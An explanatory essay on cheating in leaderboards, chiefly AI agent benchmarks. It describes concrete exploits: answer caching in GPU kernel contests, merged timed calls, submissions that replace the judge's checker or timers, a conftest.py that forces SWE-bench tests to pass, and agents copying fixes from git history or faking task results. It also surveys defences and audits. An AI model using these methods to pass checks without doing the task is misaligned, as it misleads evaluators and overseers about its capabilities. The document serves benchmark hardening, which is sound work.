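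Some reviewers cheat, as Jadiwi did while he was a Pokémon moderator. On Speedrun.com, full moderators can generally approve their own runs, but lower-ranking verifiers can't, and some leaderboards ban everyone from doing so. *Regarding the Board Verifiers* describes a team that rejected a colleague's runs for breaking a submission rule, including some it had already approved. The team later removed and banned him, saying he had insulted and threatened other members. This suggests that colleagues can check one another, but the account comes from the person who removed him.

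The WCA's most serious case of this kind involved a delegate who competed in the Fewest Moves Challenge, where contestants try to find the shortest solution to a scrambled cube. Longbehn's *WDC Report on a Case of Cheating in Fewest Moves Challenge* reports that the delegate had analysed the scrambles before competitions, partly with software. The WCA banned him for eight years, removed him as a delegate and voided his results from competitions where he had been one, except for a championship where he had not handled the scrambles. Keeping competitors away from the scrambles for their own events would prevent this kind of cheating, though small communities may struggle to find enough officials. In another case, the committee briefly banned a competition judge who had tried to cover up a competitor's altered scorecards.

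### Who answers for an agent's submission?

A ban works fairly well at cubing competitions because the competitor has to turn up in person. Online, someone who runs an AI agent can get around a ban by opening a new account or submitting the same agent through a colleague's account. Rules against multiple accounts help only if the organiser can find out who is behind each account.

Fault is also harder to assign, because different people may have built the model, written the harness and submitted the result. If an operator tells an agent to train with 30 seeds and report the best three, the operator is responsible. If a harness builder leaves the answers where an agent can read them, as Wu did with game files, the builder has made the cheating possible. If a model disables tests in one harness after another, its developer is best placed to fix the problem. A single incident can involve all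 of these failures.

The simplest rule is to hold the entrant responsible for any problem with a submission, whatever caused it. ML Marathon comes close to this by requiring entrants to check their agents' output. Under TASVideos' rule for joint work, if a banned user and a user in good standing make a run together, the one in good standing must submit it and deal with the judge. An AI leaderboard could likewise require a named person to submit each entry, hand over the logs and answer questions.

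That person may not have known what the agent did, especially if they bought it from a company. Organisers can still void the score, as Terminal-Bench did with QuantFlow's, and save bans for people who conceal logs or resubmit an entry with the same known exploit. Banning the model itself would be much too broad, because it would also exclude everyone who used it honestly.

The WCA's approach to old results could work better for agents than for people. If a reviewer finds an exploit in one entry, other entries from the same version of the agent may well contain it too. The organiser could suspend them all until the entrant supplies clean logs or reruns the tasks. Rerunning them is often possible if the entrant still has the code and access to the model, whereas a cuber can't repeat a competition from 2022.

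Appeals would still take up reviewers' time. The WCA's committees opened about 16 cases a quarter. If 1% of the more than 2,000 Parameter Golf submissions had led to a formal dispute, OpenAI would have had at least 20 to settle from one contest. An agent could also draft a long appeal in minutes. Organisers could limit this work by reopening a ruling only when the entrant supplies new evidence, such as a missing log or a successful rerun. The agent's explanation would not be enough, because AISI found that models do not reliably admit to cheating when asked.

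## How can a submission beat the judge without doing the task?

Most contest entries never reach a human reviewer. The judge runs the code, and if the checks pass, the score goes on the leaderboard. An entry that passes the checks without doing the task can therefore hold a record until somebody looks at it closely.

Some of the best-documented examples come from contests to write fast GPU kernels. A GPU is a graphics chip that does thousands of calculations in parallel, and a kernel is a program that runs on it. A typical judge generates input data, runs the kernel and compares its output with that of a slower reference program, allowing for small rounding differences. It then runs the kernel many more times to measure its speed. The comparison can confirm that an answer is right, but it can't show when the kernel computed it, and several exploits rely on this.

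### Remembered answers

In July 2026, Twinkle entered a contest to compute eigendecompositions. For each matrix (a square table of numbers), the program had to find the directions in which the matrix only stretches or shrinks things, and by how much. The judge timed 13 workloads on an NVIDIA B200 chip and ranked entries by the geometric mean of the times. Twinkle's best legitimate solver averaged 29.9 ms. After many failed attempts to improve on that, Twinkle tried an entry that stored and reused its answers, and the average fell to 1.203 ms, compared with 7.1 ms for second place.

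The entry worked like this:

1. Before starting the clock, the judge gave the program a copy of the matrices as a warm-up and checked its answers.
2. The program solved them properly and stored the answers. It labelled each set with a fingerprint made from the size of the input and 256 of its numbers.
3. The judge started the clock and sent the same matrices again.
4. The program computed the fingerprint, found the stored answers and returned them.
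5. The judge checked the answers again, and they were correct.

Computing the fingerprint took most of the 1.203 ms. The judge cleared the GPU's L2 cache, a small fast memory, before each repetition, but the program kept its answers elsewhere.

The remedy is to give the program a new input for every timed call. Keeping the inputs secret isn't enough if the judge repeats them, because the program could solve a secret matrix on the first timed call and look up the answer on the others. Copying the input doesn't help either, since the copy contains the same numbers. Twinkle also suggested starting a fresh process for each measurement, which takes longer to run but clears the program's memory between calls.

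An organiser who suspects an existing entry can test for this exploit without reading the code. If the first call takes far longer than later ones, the program may be storing something. The organiser can also change a few random numbers in a matrix the program has already seen. The largest workload contains about 168 million numbers, so the change would almost certainly miss the 256 used in the fingerprint, and the program would return its old answer. That answer fails the check if the change is large enough.

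Testing a submission on new inputs doesn't help if the correct answer hardly depends on them. In *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), METR, a group that evaluates AI models, says it dropped tasks whose outputs varied too little between random seeds, because a program could pass them with a stored answer. In one kind of task from KernelBench, a widely used set of kernel-writing problems, the last two steps always produced a table of ones, so a program could return the ones without calculating anything.

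### Fifteen calls in one

The next exploit did all the required work but made each call look faster. It appeared in a contest for grouped matrix multiplication, in which a single call multiplies several pairs of matrices. The contest ran from 17 January to 13 February 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Blackwell NVFP4 Hackathon Terms and Conditions*. The judge called the program 15 times and divided the total time by 15.

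An agent's entry used the early calls to learn which inputs to expect. It then did the work of all 15 calls in one call and returned finished results for the other 14. GPU MODE (2026) measured the effect on the contest's four test cases. In the table, K is the number of products the program adds to get each number in the answer, and times are in microseconds (µs, millionths of a second).

| Test case | One call by itself | All 15 calls merged | Merged time ÷ 15 | False speedup |
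|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 7168 | 55.07 | Exploit switched off | – | None |
| K = 2048 | 39.23 | 345.98 | 23.07 | 1.70 times |
| K = 4096 | 21.34 | 126.98 | 8.47 | 2.52 times |
| K = 1536 | 18.75 | 72.51 | 4.83 | 3.88 times |

Merging saves time because a kernel takes time to start. GPU MODE found that this kernel needed about 19.5 µs to start, however little work followed. Fifteen separate calls start it 15 times, while the merged call starts it once. The speedup is false because someone using the program to solve one problem can't merge it with 14 that haven't arrived yet. In the last case, that person would wait 18.75 µs, not 4.83 µs.

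The entry turned the exploit off when K was above 4096. When GPU MODE forced it on for K = 7168, the merged call did 15 times the work of a single call in 13.9 times the time. The gain was only about 8% because start-up is a small part of such a long calculation. The cutoff suggests that the agent had worked out when merging was worthwhile.

An earlier proposed fix would have copied and shuffled the inputs before each round. In *Fix batch-and-skip benchmark exploit via per-call timing*, nataliakokoromyti pointed out that the program could still recognise the copies by their shapes, collect all 15 and process them together. nataliakokoromyti instead proposed timing each call separately, waiting for the GPU to finish before making the next call, and checking every answer immediately. Until then, the judge had checked only the last of the 15 answers because of an indentation error.

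When another contributor tried this repair on a legitimate kernel, the measured time was about 266 µs, compared with 23 µs under a lighter judge, so the leaderboard would mostly measure the judge's own delays. The contributor suggested a faster check, in which the judge takes a fingerprint of the output when a call returns and another after the last call. If the two differ, the program filled in the answer after the call had returned. This check added only about 14% to the measured time. It can miss a change because each fingerprint covers only a sample of the numbers, but a program can't easily evade it without knowing which numbers the judge will sample.

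The fingerprint detects work done late but not work done early. Timing each call separately doesn't prevent early work, because if the first call did everything and the other 14 took almost no time, the average would be the same. But a program needs a call's input to do that call's work early, so the judge can prevent this by using new numbers for every call and releasing them only when the call begins. This also prevents the program from reusing remembered answers.

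### A submission that rewrites the judge

Neither remedy helps if the submission can change the judge. *GPU MODE Home Challenge Evaluator Audit* (josusanmartin, March 2026) reported that this was possible on GPU MODE's leaderboards. The judge loaded its functions for generating inputs and checking answers, then loaded the submission into the same running Python program. Python lets any code in a program replace functions defined elsewhere in it, so a submission could replace the judge's answer-checking function with one that approved everything.

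josusanmartin confirmed the exploit on 11 leaderboards by submitting entries that the live judge accepted. On an image-filtering task, the false entry scored 11.5 µs and the next best 39,927 µs. A program that does nothing still takes a few microseconds to call and time, so false entries on the same type of chip tended to get similar scores whatever the task. On a task that counts how often each value occurs, the false score of 8.77 µs was only about twice as fast as the next entry's 18.1 µs, and might not have attracted attention.

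The audit counts the exploit as verified on the 11 boards where josusanmartin tested it. Other contests used judges with the same design, but josusanmartin hadn't tried the exploit on them and called them only "likely exploitable". The audit lists other people's suspicious entries separately and advises against calling them confirmed exploits unless GPU MODE's team checks them independently.

That caution was justified. On three boards for AMD chips, another user's scores of 4.3 to 4.7 µs were close to those of josusanmartin's false entries. On two of these boards, the best score that clearly reflected real work was 82 µs or more, so the resemblance is strong evidence that the other user's scores were false too. On the third it was 13.2 µs, and a better method might explain a threefold lead. But the audit's proposed public notice states that two other users had exploited the flaw. That is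 a stronger claim than the audit's own grading supports, although one of the two had submitted a file whose name began with "poc", for "proof of concept".

josusanmartin's false entries also appeared on the public boards. Speedrun.com would probably have closed the account of anyone who tested its moderators that way. A live test does show that the exploit works on the real system, but an organiser could let researchers do this on a private copy of the leaderboard.

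### The physical floor

Two users had scores of exactly one nanosecond (a billionth of a second), including on a matrix multiplication task. No chip could do the work in that time, so anyone can reject these scores without seeing the code.

One of the task's test cases multiplies a 4096 × 4096 matrix by a 4096 × 5120 matrix. The answer contains 4096 × 5120 numbers, and each requires 4096 multiplications and about as many additions:

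2 × 4096 × 5120 × 4096 ≈ 172 billion operations

Doing this in a nanosecond would require 172 billion billion floating-point operations a second. An NVIDIA H100, one of the chips on which the score appeared, can do at most about 990 trillion a second with 16-bit numbers. The claimed speed is more than 170,000 times higher.

The same reasoning gives a physical floor for any task whose minimum work is known. A chip has to do the calculations and also has to move the data in and out of its main memory. Even if it does both at once, it can't finish before the slower of the two:

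floor = the larger of (operations ÷ peak calculation speed) and (bytes moved ÷ peak memory speed)

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* calculates the minimum time an H100 needs to multiply two 4096 × 4096 matrices of 16-bit numbers. The calculations take at least 0.138 ms and moving the data takes at least 0.029 ms, so the minimum is the larger of the two, 0.138 ms. A real kernel will normally take longer, because the formula assumes that the chip starts instantly and runs at full speed throughout.

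That generous assumption makes the floor unlikely to reject an honest entry, but it also allows some cheating. If an honest kernel takes 0.30 ms, a cheat that skips half the work and reports 0.20 ms is still above the floor. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA benchmark of 235 kernel tasks, found that a kernel could be ten times faster than the standard software and still more than ten times slower than the floor. A cheat could fake a further tenfold speedup on such a kernel without going below the floor.

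A floor calculated this way could not have caught the merged calls. The GPU did the work of 15 calls in the measured time, so it can't have exceeded its limits, and dividing both the work and the time by 15 doesn't change the speed. Merging the calls saved time by reducing start-up overhead, which the floor leaves out.

Twinkle's remembered answers would probably have passed too. The largest workload requires the chip to read and write about 1.34 billion bytes, which takes a B200 at least 0.17 ms at its peak memory speed of 8 trillion bytes a second. The entry's average time was about seven times that. A minimum time based on the number of calculations might have been higher, but entrants could choose any method, and it's hard to say how few operations the best one would need.

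Lin and colleagues build the floor into the score itself:

score = (baseline − floor) ÷ ((entry − floor) + (baseline − floor))

Here "entry" is the kernel's time and "baseline" is the time of an existing good solution. If the floor is 50 µs and the baseline is 100 µs, a kernel that takes 100 µs scores 0.5, one that takes 75 µs scores 0.67, and one at the floor scores 1. If a kernel beats the floor, Lin and colleagues inspect both the kernel and their own calculation. This is sensible because they calculate the floor from input sizes, and a kernel might legitimately save work by taking advantage of repetition in the data.

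Running floor checks on every entry takes little compute. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues include them among the defences they use in live contests (*We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*).

### Keeping the judge out of reach

The judges that josusanmartin examined relied on functions that a submission could replace. An organiser can prevent this by running the checking code in a separate process, whose memory the submission can't change by replacing Python functions. The organiser can also calculate the official score with a clean copy of the scoring code kept elsewhere.

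*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested the clean copy on a related problem. Agents had to improve a machine-learning model by editing code in a folder that also held the scoring program and the test data, so they could cheat by changing the scoring program or training on the test data. Atinafu and Cohen compared four sets of restrictions, called trust regimes, first using scripted attacks that tried both methods and then using ordinary agents asked only to improve the score.

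| Trust regime | Scoring program | Test data during training | Scripted attacks that worked | Ordinary runs with a false score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *mutable* | Agent can change it | Readable | Both | 50% |
| *evalhashlock* | Clean copy outside the folder | Readable | Training on test data | 0% |
| *train_deny* | Agent can change it | Blocked | Changing the scoring program | 50% |
| *full_locked* | Clean copy outside the folder | Blocked | Neither | 0% |

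Each defence stopped one method and had no effect on the other in all 120 scripted runs for each combination of regime and model. The ordinary agents never tried to read the test data, so the clean copy was enough for them.

The 50% figure is weak evidence of how often agents cheat in general. Atinafu and Cohen used two small language models, TinyLlama and a seven-billion-parameter Qwen. They also counted any change to the scoring program as attempted tampering, even though nobody had told the agents to leave it alone. The rate was the same for both models, and the study used two agent designs, so one design may have changed the program every time and the other never.

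Atinafu and Cohen found no false positives, but this was an easy test because the control agent made no changes. An honest agent that edits its training code would be more likely to set off a false alarm. Using the clean copy also made ordinary agents' runs take about 25% to 31% longer. And because Atinafu and Cohen logged file access from inside the running program, an agent that started a second program could have read the test data without leaving a record.

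Separating the processes is harder when the judge has to measure speed. The clock needs to start and stop close to the kernel, and if the timing code runs in the kernel's process, the kernel may be able to alter it. josusanmartin suspected that the one-nanosecond scores came about this way. SOL-ExecBench runs each submission in its own process and prepares the reference answers elsewhere, but it still checks before and after each run that nobody has replaced the timing functions.

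A submission can also cheat by slowing the program it is compared with. KernelBench scores a kernel by dividing the reference program's time by the kernel's time. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that found the reference program in memory and made it do extra work before each timed run, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862 times. Agents found this attack twice when they could read the judge's source code, but never in 49 attempts without it. Timing the two programs in separate processes prevents the attack.

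### What agents tried at NVIDIA

Lin and colleagues used AI agents to write strong solutions for the 235 tasks in SOL-ExecBench. Their checks rejected 589 submissions (14.5% of the total) for reward hacking, although they hadn't set out to collect exploits. They list each exploit method with the defence they used against it.

| What the submission did | Defence |
|---|---|
| Calculated with 16-bit numbers in a task that needed 32-bit ones | Smaller permitted errors |
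| Replaced the function that reports the time | Check that the timing functions are unchanged |
| Put work in a queue that the clock didn't cover | Allow only one queue |
| Saved an answer and returned it during timing | Copy inputs to new memory addresses, and have an AI reviewer read the code |
| Ran work in background threads | Count the active threads |
| Used a software feature that runs tasks in parallel | Have an AI reviewer read the code |
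| Returned an object that did the calculation only when the judge checked it | Accept only ordinary output data |
| Stopped calculating after passing the first check | Check several times with random inputs |

Lower precision was the most common reason for rejection, accounting for 259 submissions. Another 134 replaced timing functions, 100 used a hidden queue and 67 returned saved answers. The remaining types were rare. Lower precision is also the closest of these to honest optimisation, because many AI programs don't need 32-bit accuracy. Lin and colleagues allow it if the result stays within tight error limits and the input and output formats match. The 14.5% figure therefore depends partly on where they set those limits. They don't report how many of the 589 submissions were honest, or how many exploits they missed.

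The hidden queue works because the main processor places work for the GPU in a queue, called a stream, and carries on without waiting for it to finish. The judge times only one stream, so a kernel that puts its work in another can return before the work is done. SOL-ExecBench bans extra streams, though some honest kernels use them to run faster. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) doesn't need this ban because it puts each kernel into the software that runs a language model for users, then measures how long users would wait for text. Work in another stream still delays the text, so the measurement includes it.

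Copying an input to a new memory address stops a program from reusing saved answers only if the program recognises inputs by their address. Twinkle's entry recognised them by their contents, so copying would not have stopped it. SOL-ExecBench relies on its AI reviewer to notice this kind of caching in the code. Some submissions made that harder by including machine code disguised as text, which a reviewer reading the source can't easily interpret.

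One submission recorded GPU operations so that it could replay them quickly. The main calculation ran on a different stream, so it wasn't recorded. The first pass had left correct answers in the output memory, so the output still looked correct even though the replays did almost nothing. Lin and colleagues class this as an exploit, but an honest programmer could make the same mistake. A judge could catch it by overwriting the output memory before each call and checking the answer afterwards.

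Old answers can also come from the reference program. If the judge runs the reference and then releases its memory, the kernel may receive the same memory for its own output, with the correct answer already in it. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) prevents this by keeping the reference answer in memory until the check is over.

### Defences that reject honest work

Organisers usually learn about these exploits one at a time. Zhong and colleagues tried to find and fix them in advance with three AI agents. A "hacker" looks for a way to pass without doing the task, a "fixer" changes the judge to block it, and a "solver" submits an honest solution to check that the new judge still accepts it. They repeat this until the hacker fails or the budget runs out.

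On KernelBench, the process added six kinds of defence, including separate processes, protected timing and unpredictable random seeds. Zhong and colleagues then tested the new judge with 133 attacks based on 15 published exploits. The success rate fell from 62% to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, two stronger models attacking without hints, succeeded in 76% and 61% of attempts against the old judge and in none against the new one.

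But at first the new judge also rejected every honest solution. To save time, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver with KernelBench's reference program, which never uses the standard function for loading custom GPU code. Almost any honest entrant would have needed that function, but the fixer blocked it along with the exploits, and the reference program still passed. After Zhong and colleagues had the fixer relax two defences, the judge accepted 98% of Gemini's honest solutions and 92% of Claude's, while the attacks still failed. One of the relaxed defences was a form of process isolation that had broken honest kernels that called NVIDIA's maths library directly.

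The zero also reflects a high threshold, because Zhong and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it reported a speedup of at least 12 times. They chose that threshold to exclude some arguably legitimate kernels that gained 10 to 12 times from lower precision. An exploit like the merged calls, which gained at most 3.88 times, would therefore have counted as a failed attack. The new judge may also stop exploits with smaller speedups, but this test can't establish that.

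An organiser who tightens a judge should therefore first run it on a varied set of honest entries, including some that use unusual but permitted methods. Past winners that reviewers have already examined would be a good source. If the stricter judge rejects one of these entries, the organiser can find out why before using the judge on new submissions.

### When is it fair to reuse work?

Saving answers is often good engineering. If a company's customers keep asking for the eigendecomposition of the same matrix, its software should store the result. Twinkle argued that such a service could honestly report 1.203 ms, and that a benchmark could publish separate times for new and repeated inputs. In the contest, however, the other leading entries apparently did the calculation during the timed call, so comparing their times with that of a lookup was meaningless.

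Merging calls can be fair for the same reason. A server that receives 15 requests at once may well process them together. The contest entry was unfair because the judge was supposed to measure one call at a time. If organisers want to reward merging, they can give the program all 15 problems in a single call and time that.

Some reuse is harmless even when every input is new. Twinkle's honest solver kept its working memory and its connection to NVIDIA's library between calls. These depend only on the size of the problem, so anyone who used the program repeatedly would get the same benefit. A judge that starts a new process for every measurement should therefore allow an untimed warm-up on a different input of the same size. Otherwise every measurement will include the program's setup time.

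It is harder to decide how far a program may be tailored to the test. Twinkle's honest solver examined each matrix and chose a method to suit it. When nearly all the stretching factors were close to 1 or −1, it took about 8.4 ms, while a general method took more than 100 ms. It would do the same for any such matrix outside the contest. But the contest's organisers had announced which kinds of matrix they would use, and Twinkle wrote special methods for several of those kinds.

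An early version of MLPerf's *inference rules*, for a benchmark of AI hardware and software, forbids programs from containing any information about the content of the test data. Parts of Twinkle's honest solver might break a strict reading of that rule. GPU MODE left the solver's entry of about 40 ms in the ranking, in 27th place.

Organisers can avoid some of these arguments by setting the rules in advance. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for kernels on Ascend AI chips, includes its defences in the published specification instead of leaving them to a later review of the leaderboard. The specification for a speed contest should state what a program may keep between calls, whether it may combine calls and how much it may assume about the inputs. An agent that reads those rules can then tell a permitted optimisation from an exploit.

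## What have audits of AI agent leaderboards found?

A leaderboard for AI agents usually combines dozens or hundreds of tasks, so a single entry can contain both honest passes and false ones. In April 2026, Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, announced that its community had found several invalid results, and it tightened the rules for its 2.0 leaderboard in response.

### Terminal-Bench's two offences

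Terminal-Bench uses "cheating" only for what the submitter does, and punishes it more severely than reward hacking by a model. Reward hacking usually means that the model found the solution to a public task online, and any attempt that involved it scores zero. If the submitter cheated, Terminal-Bench removes the whole entry and decides case by case whether the company may submit again.

OpenBlock broke the rules twice with its agent OB-1. It changed the time limits in its original entry for version 1.0, said it hadn't known this was cheating, and resubmitted soon after. It also stored encrypted solutions inside the agent's program file. Terminal-Bench removed OB-1 for this, and OpenBlock publicly apologised. The explanation for the time limits is plausible, because a time limit can look like an ordinary setting, but it's hard to think of an innocent reason to encrypt the answers.

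ForgeCode's agent starts by writing notes in a file called AGENTS.md. In several attempts, it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in the notes. Terminal-Bench scored those attempts zero, the penalty for reward hacking. ForgeCode designed the note-writing step, which makes it harder to attribute the reward hacking to the agent alone, but Terminal-Bench's notice doesn't say that ForgeCode told the agent to look for solutions.

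Terminal-Bench now runs an AI reviewer over the trajectory of every passing attempt. Submitters can challenge its findings, and Terminal-Bench promised to publish the reviewer so that they could check their entries before uploading them. Access to the reviewer helps honest companies avoid surprises, but a dishonest one could keep adjusting its entry until nothing gets flagged. Terminal-Bench requires trajectories only for passes, so nobody can use them to count the attempts in which an agent tried to cheat and failed.

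Trajectories are also less reliable for detecting cheating by submitters than cheating by models. The submitter's own harness normally writes the log, so the log could omit a step in which the harness decrypts an answer. Terminal-Bench automatically checks for altered settings but relies on its community to find other cheating afterward. Zhong and colleagues argue that no fix to a judge can stop a developer who controls the harness from giving the agent the answers.

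Outsiders can still look for patterns if the logs are public. Zhong and colleagues report that Stein, Brown and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent search large collections of logs and found both reward hacking and cheating by developers across nine benchmarks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the same work in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* and note that such failures often become visible only across many logs. The model may have remembered an unexplained answer that appears in one log, but the harness is a likelier source if unexplained answers appear in every log from one company.

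### Answers left in the git history

Public logs also helped outsiders assess a flaw in SWE-bench, the benchmark of real software bugs. Each task gives the agent a copy of a project from just before its developers fixed the bug. The copy included the project's git history, which records changes to the code. SWE-bench's maintainers had tried to remove later changes from this history but missed some, so an agent could find the fix and copy it. A user called jacobkahn reported this in September 2025, and the maintainers released corrected copies. They said that only a small share of runs had used the loophole, mostly with recent models, though their initial search of the logs was brief.

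IQuest-Coder-V1's developers claimed a score of 81.4%, but Wang and colleagues report that the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the history. Those answers were worth about 20 points, yet the corrected score was 76.2%, only about five points lower, so the model could apparently have solved most of those tasks without copying. The number of copied answers therefore shows how often the model cheated, but overstates how much the cheating raised its score.

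Rerunning a benchmark without the loophole measures the gain more directly. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, built a harness that deletes the git history before the agent starts and restores it for scoring. The harness also blocks network access except to approved sites that supply software packages. Cursor reran SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual with this harness and reported a growing gap between the strict and ordinary scores. Some of that gap may not come from cheating, because programmers legitimately consult old changes and online documentation, which the strict harness also removes. Cursor also prefers benchmarks built from private code, including its own CursorBench, so it has some interest in the result.

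### Attacking benchmarks in advance

These problems were found only after scores had been published. To find flaws earlier, Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, an AI tool that attacks a benchmark before other agents run on it. BenchJack reads the benchmark's code to find where the judge relies on anything an agent can influence. It compares those places with eight types of flaw drawn from past incidents, then writes and runs an exploit designed to get the highest possible score without solving any task. The exploit must go through the official scoring command and use only information and actions available to a model in a normal run.

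On SWE-bench Verified, an agent can pass every test with nine lines of code. The judge tests the agent's repaired code with a program called PyTest, which automatically loads a file named conftest.py if it finds one. Before running the tests, the judge restores its own test files but leaves any new files the agent has created. The exploit adds a conftest.py that changes each test's result to a pass.

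BenchJack reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks. The exception was AgentBench, which mixes several kinds of task, and even there the exploit passed every task in one section. The main flaws were often the same:

| Main flaw | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The agent and the judge share an environment | SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench |
| The judge trusts output that the agent can alter | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, OSWorld |
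| The agent can reach the answers | MLE-Bench, WebArena |
| The judge executes what the agent sends it | NetArena, AgentBench |
| The scoring logic has gaps | MLE-Bench |
| The judge matches text too loosely | WebArena |

BenchJack listed 219 flaws, but this total is a poor guide to how vulnerable the benchmarks are. Most of the flaws affect either a single task or every task in a benchmark, and a flaw that affects every task matters more than dozens that each affect one. Some flaws can be exploited only in combination with others. Unnecessary internet access, for example, is harmless if there is nothing useful to find online.

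Wang and four of the same colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, had reported a similar result in April 2026. According to Zhong and colleagues, seven kinds of attack succeeded almost every time across eight benchmarks in that earlier work.

These exploits show that entrants could have cheated, but they aren't evidence that the scores on those leaderboards are false. To find out whether anyone used an exploit, an organiser has to examine the entries. For the SWE-bench exploit this would be easy, because the extra conftest.py would be in the agent's submitted code, and the organiser could search old submissions for it. If an agent had instead read the answers from a file, the organiser would need its trajectory.

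Estimates of how many tasks an attacker can cheat on also depend heavily on what the attacker knows. Zhong and colleagues asked three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) to pass 1,968 command-line tasks without solving them, and didn't show them the judges' code. The models succeeded on 323, or 16%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 they succeeded on 13 of 89 tasks, while BenchJack, which could read the judge's code, succeeded on nearly all of Terminal-Bench.

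One of the 323 tasks asked the agent to set up a virtual display with three screen sizes. Some agents faked this by installing empty packages with the right names. Others started a dummy process that looked like the display program, or replaced the command that lists screen sizes with a script that printed the expected three. Blocking one of these tricks would not have prevented the others.

Zhong and colleagues used an AI reviewer to separate these exploits from honest solutions, since a model told to cheat may still solve the task honestly. The reviewer classed 75% of the 4,848 passing trajectories as exploits. They then manually checked the first 49 tasks with a flagged exploit and found no false positives.

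### How well do repairs work?

Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent repair each judge after BenchJack had beaten it. The original exploit then almost always failed. But when BenchJack attacked the repaired judges afresh, its success rate fell by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. On others, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, new exploits still worked on many tasks. Wang and colleagues attribute this to basic design, because a small patch can't, for example, separate a judge from an agent that runs in the same process.

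Three rounds of attack and repair brought the attack success rate below 10% on the four better-designed benchmarks, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. BenchJack, running on Claude Code, could no longer find an exploit in those two, but a stronger attacker might. The procedure also doesn't include an honest solver, so a judge that rejected every submission would also produce a rate of zero.

Zhong and colleagues' hacker-fixer loop does include an honest solver, and their test on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks gives some idea of what repairs cost. They ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash, then tested the repaired judges with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro:

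| Type of attempt by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Passed before repair | Passed after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Attack using a published exploit as a hint | 50% | 39% |
| Attack without hints | 39% | 17% |
| Honest solution | 76% | 65% |

The repairs blocked more than half of the unaided attacks but lowered the pass rate for honest agents by 11 percentage points. In one task, agents had to debug a program for logistic regression, a common statistical method. The repaired judge compared the program's intermediate calculations with a reference, which stopped agents from faking a signal that the program had finished. But it also rejected honest agents that used a slightly different version of the method. An organiser who installed these judges would therefore need to rerun old entries before comparing them with new ones.

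The published exploits were harder to stop, perhaps because people had devised them and the loop can fix only what its own attacker finds. Some tasks cannot be fixed. For example, one asks the agent to destroy a file by overwriting it several times, but in the test environment the result looks identical to an ordinary deletion.

### Open routes and confirmed leaks

*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) covers nine configurations on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, each consisting of a benchmark and the agent software that runs it. For each, Yang and colleagues considered whether answers could have leaked to the model during training, through a search while it worked, or through the harness and its prompts. They used separate columns for the risk of a leak and the evidence that one happened.

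The auditors could not rule out any of the 27 possible routes, but they ruled out a route only if they had complete evidence that it was blocked, and they counted missing records as unknown. They confirmed leaks in four configurations, all through the harness or its prompts. The leaks in AssistantBench, SciCode and TAU-bench Airline were still present, while the one in USACO affected an older version.

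These findings required judgment. Two members of the team separately assessed whether each of the nine configurations had an incident, and they agreed on only four before discussing their answers. The leaderboard's own records listed 29 visits to copies of the GAIA benchmark by one agent, but the audit covered a different agent on GAIA, so Yang and colleagues left that entry undecided.

To see how easily an agent might find answers, one audit ran 40 web searches about 20 SWE-bench tasks, and 35 of them returned a page linked to the task in the top ten results. Seven searches led directly to the solution and another 23 to part of it. An agent with a search tool could therefore easily come across an answer, though this test can't show that any did.

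Yang and colleagues then tested whether models seemed to remember SWE-bench from training. They gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash a bug report and asked which files the fix had changed, without showing them the code. They paired each SWE-bench bug with a similar bug from the same project that wasn't in the benchmark. A model that had memorised the benchmark should do better on the SWE-bench bugs than on the matched ones.

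In SWE-bench, 31.7% of the bug reports gave the answer away by naming a file that needed changing, as did 28.6% of the other reports. Yang and colleagues removed every pair in which either report did this, along with one pair whose reports described the same bug, which left 100 of their 199 pairs.

| Model | Correct on SWE-bench bugs | Correct on matched bugs | Difference in points (95% interval) |
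|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71% | 61% | 10 (−3 to 23) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64% | 57% | 7 (−7 to 21) |

Both differences point towards memorisation, but both intervals include zero, so Yang and colleagues call the result inconclusive. If the true difference were ten points, a similar study would need roughly 170 pairs for the expected interval to just exclude zero. Even a clear difference might not be due to memorisation, because people chose the tasks in this version of SWE-bench partly for their clear bug reports.

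In a second test, Yang and colleagues asked the models to reproduce lines from the original fix. They discarded the results after checking the scoring program against their own reading of the answers. Among the answers they read, five reproduced part of a fix, but the program had detected only one of these. Without this check, they could have reported the program's low count as evidence that models rarely memorise fixes.

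### Cheating that left the ranking unchanged

Cheating can have almost no effect on the results of a well-protected benchmark. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or speeding up a database. Each model attempted each task eight times, for a total of 2,912 attempts. AI reviewers read every attempt, and people checked each finding that counted.

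Auditors found 38 attempts (1.3%) in which an agent tried to raise its score without doing the intended work. Eight of these had earned any points. Setting those eight scores to zero lowered models' averages by at most 0.13 percentage points and did not change their ranking.

The benchmark's design accounts for much of this. When an agent finishes, Cole and colleagues copy only the files it was supposed to produce and score them on a separate, offline judge with clean checking code and hidden test cases. Before accepting a task, they had agents try to beat the judge, sometimes with access to its source code. In the real runs, the model Inkling tried to hide forbidden changes by editing a tool that collects changed files, but the judge used its own copy of the tool. GPT-6.1 Sol tried to guess the random seeds behind the hidden cases and failed. Cole and colleagues also ran all the models themselves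 in one harness, so no company could supply an agent with answers built in.

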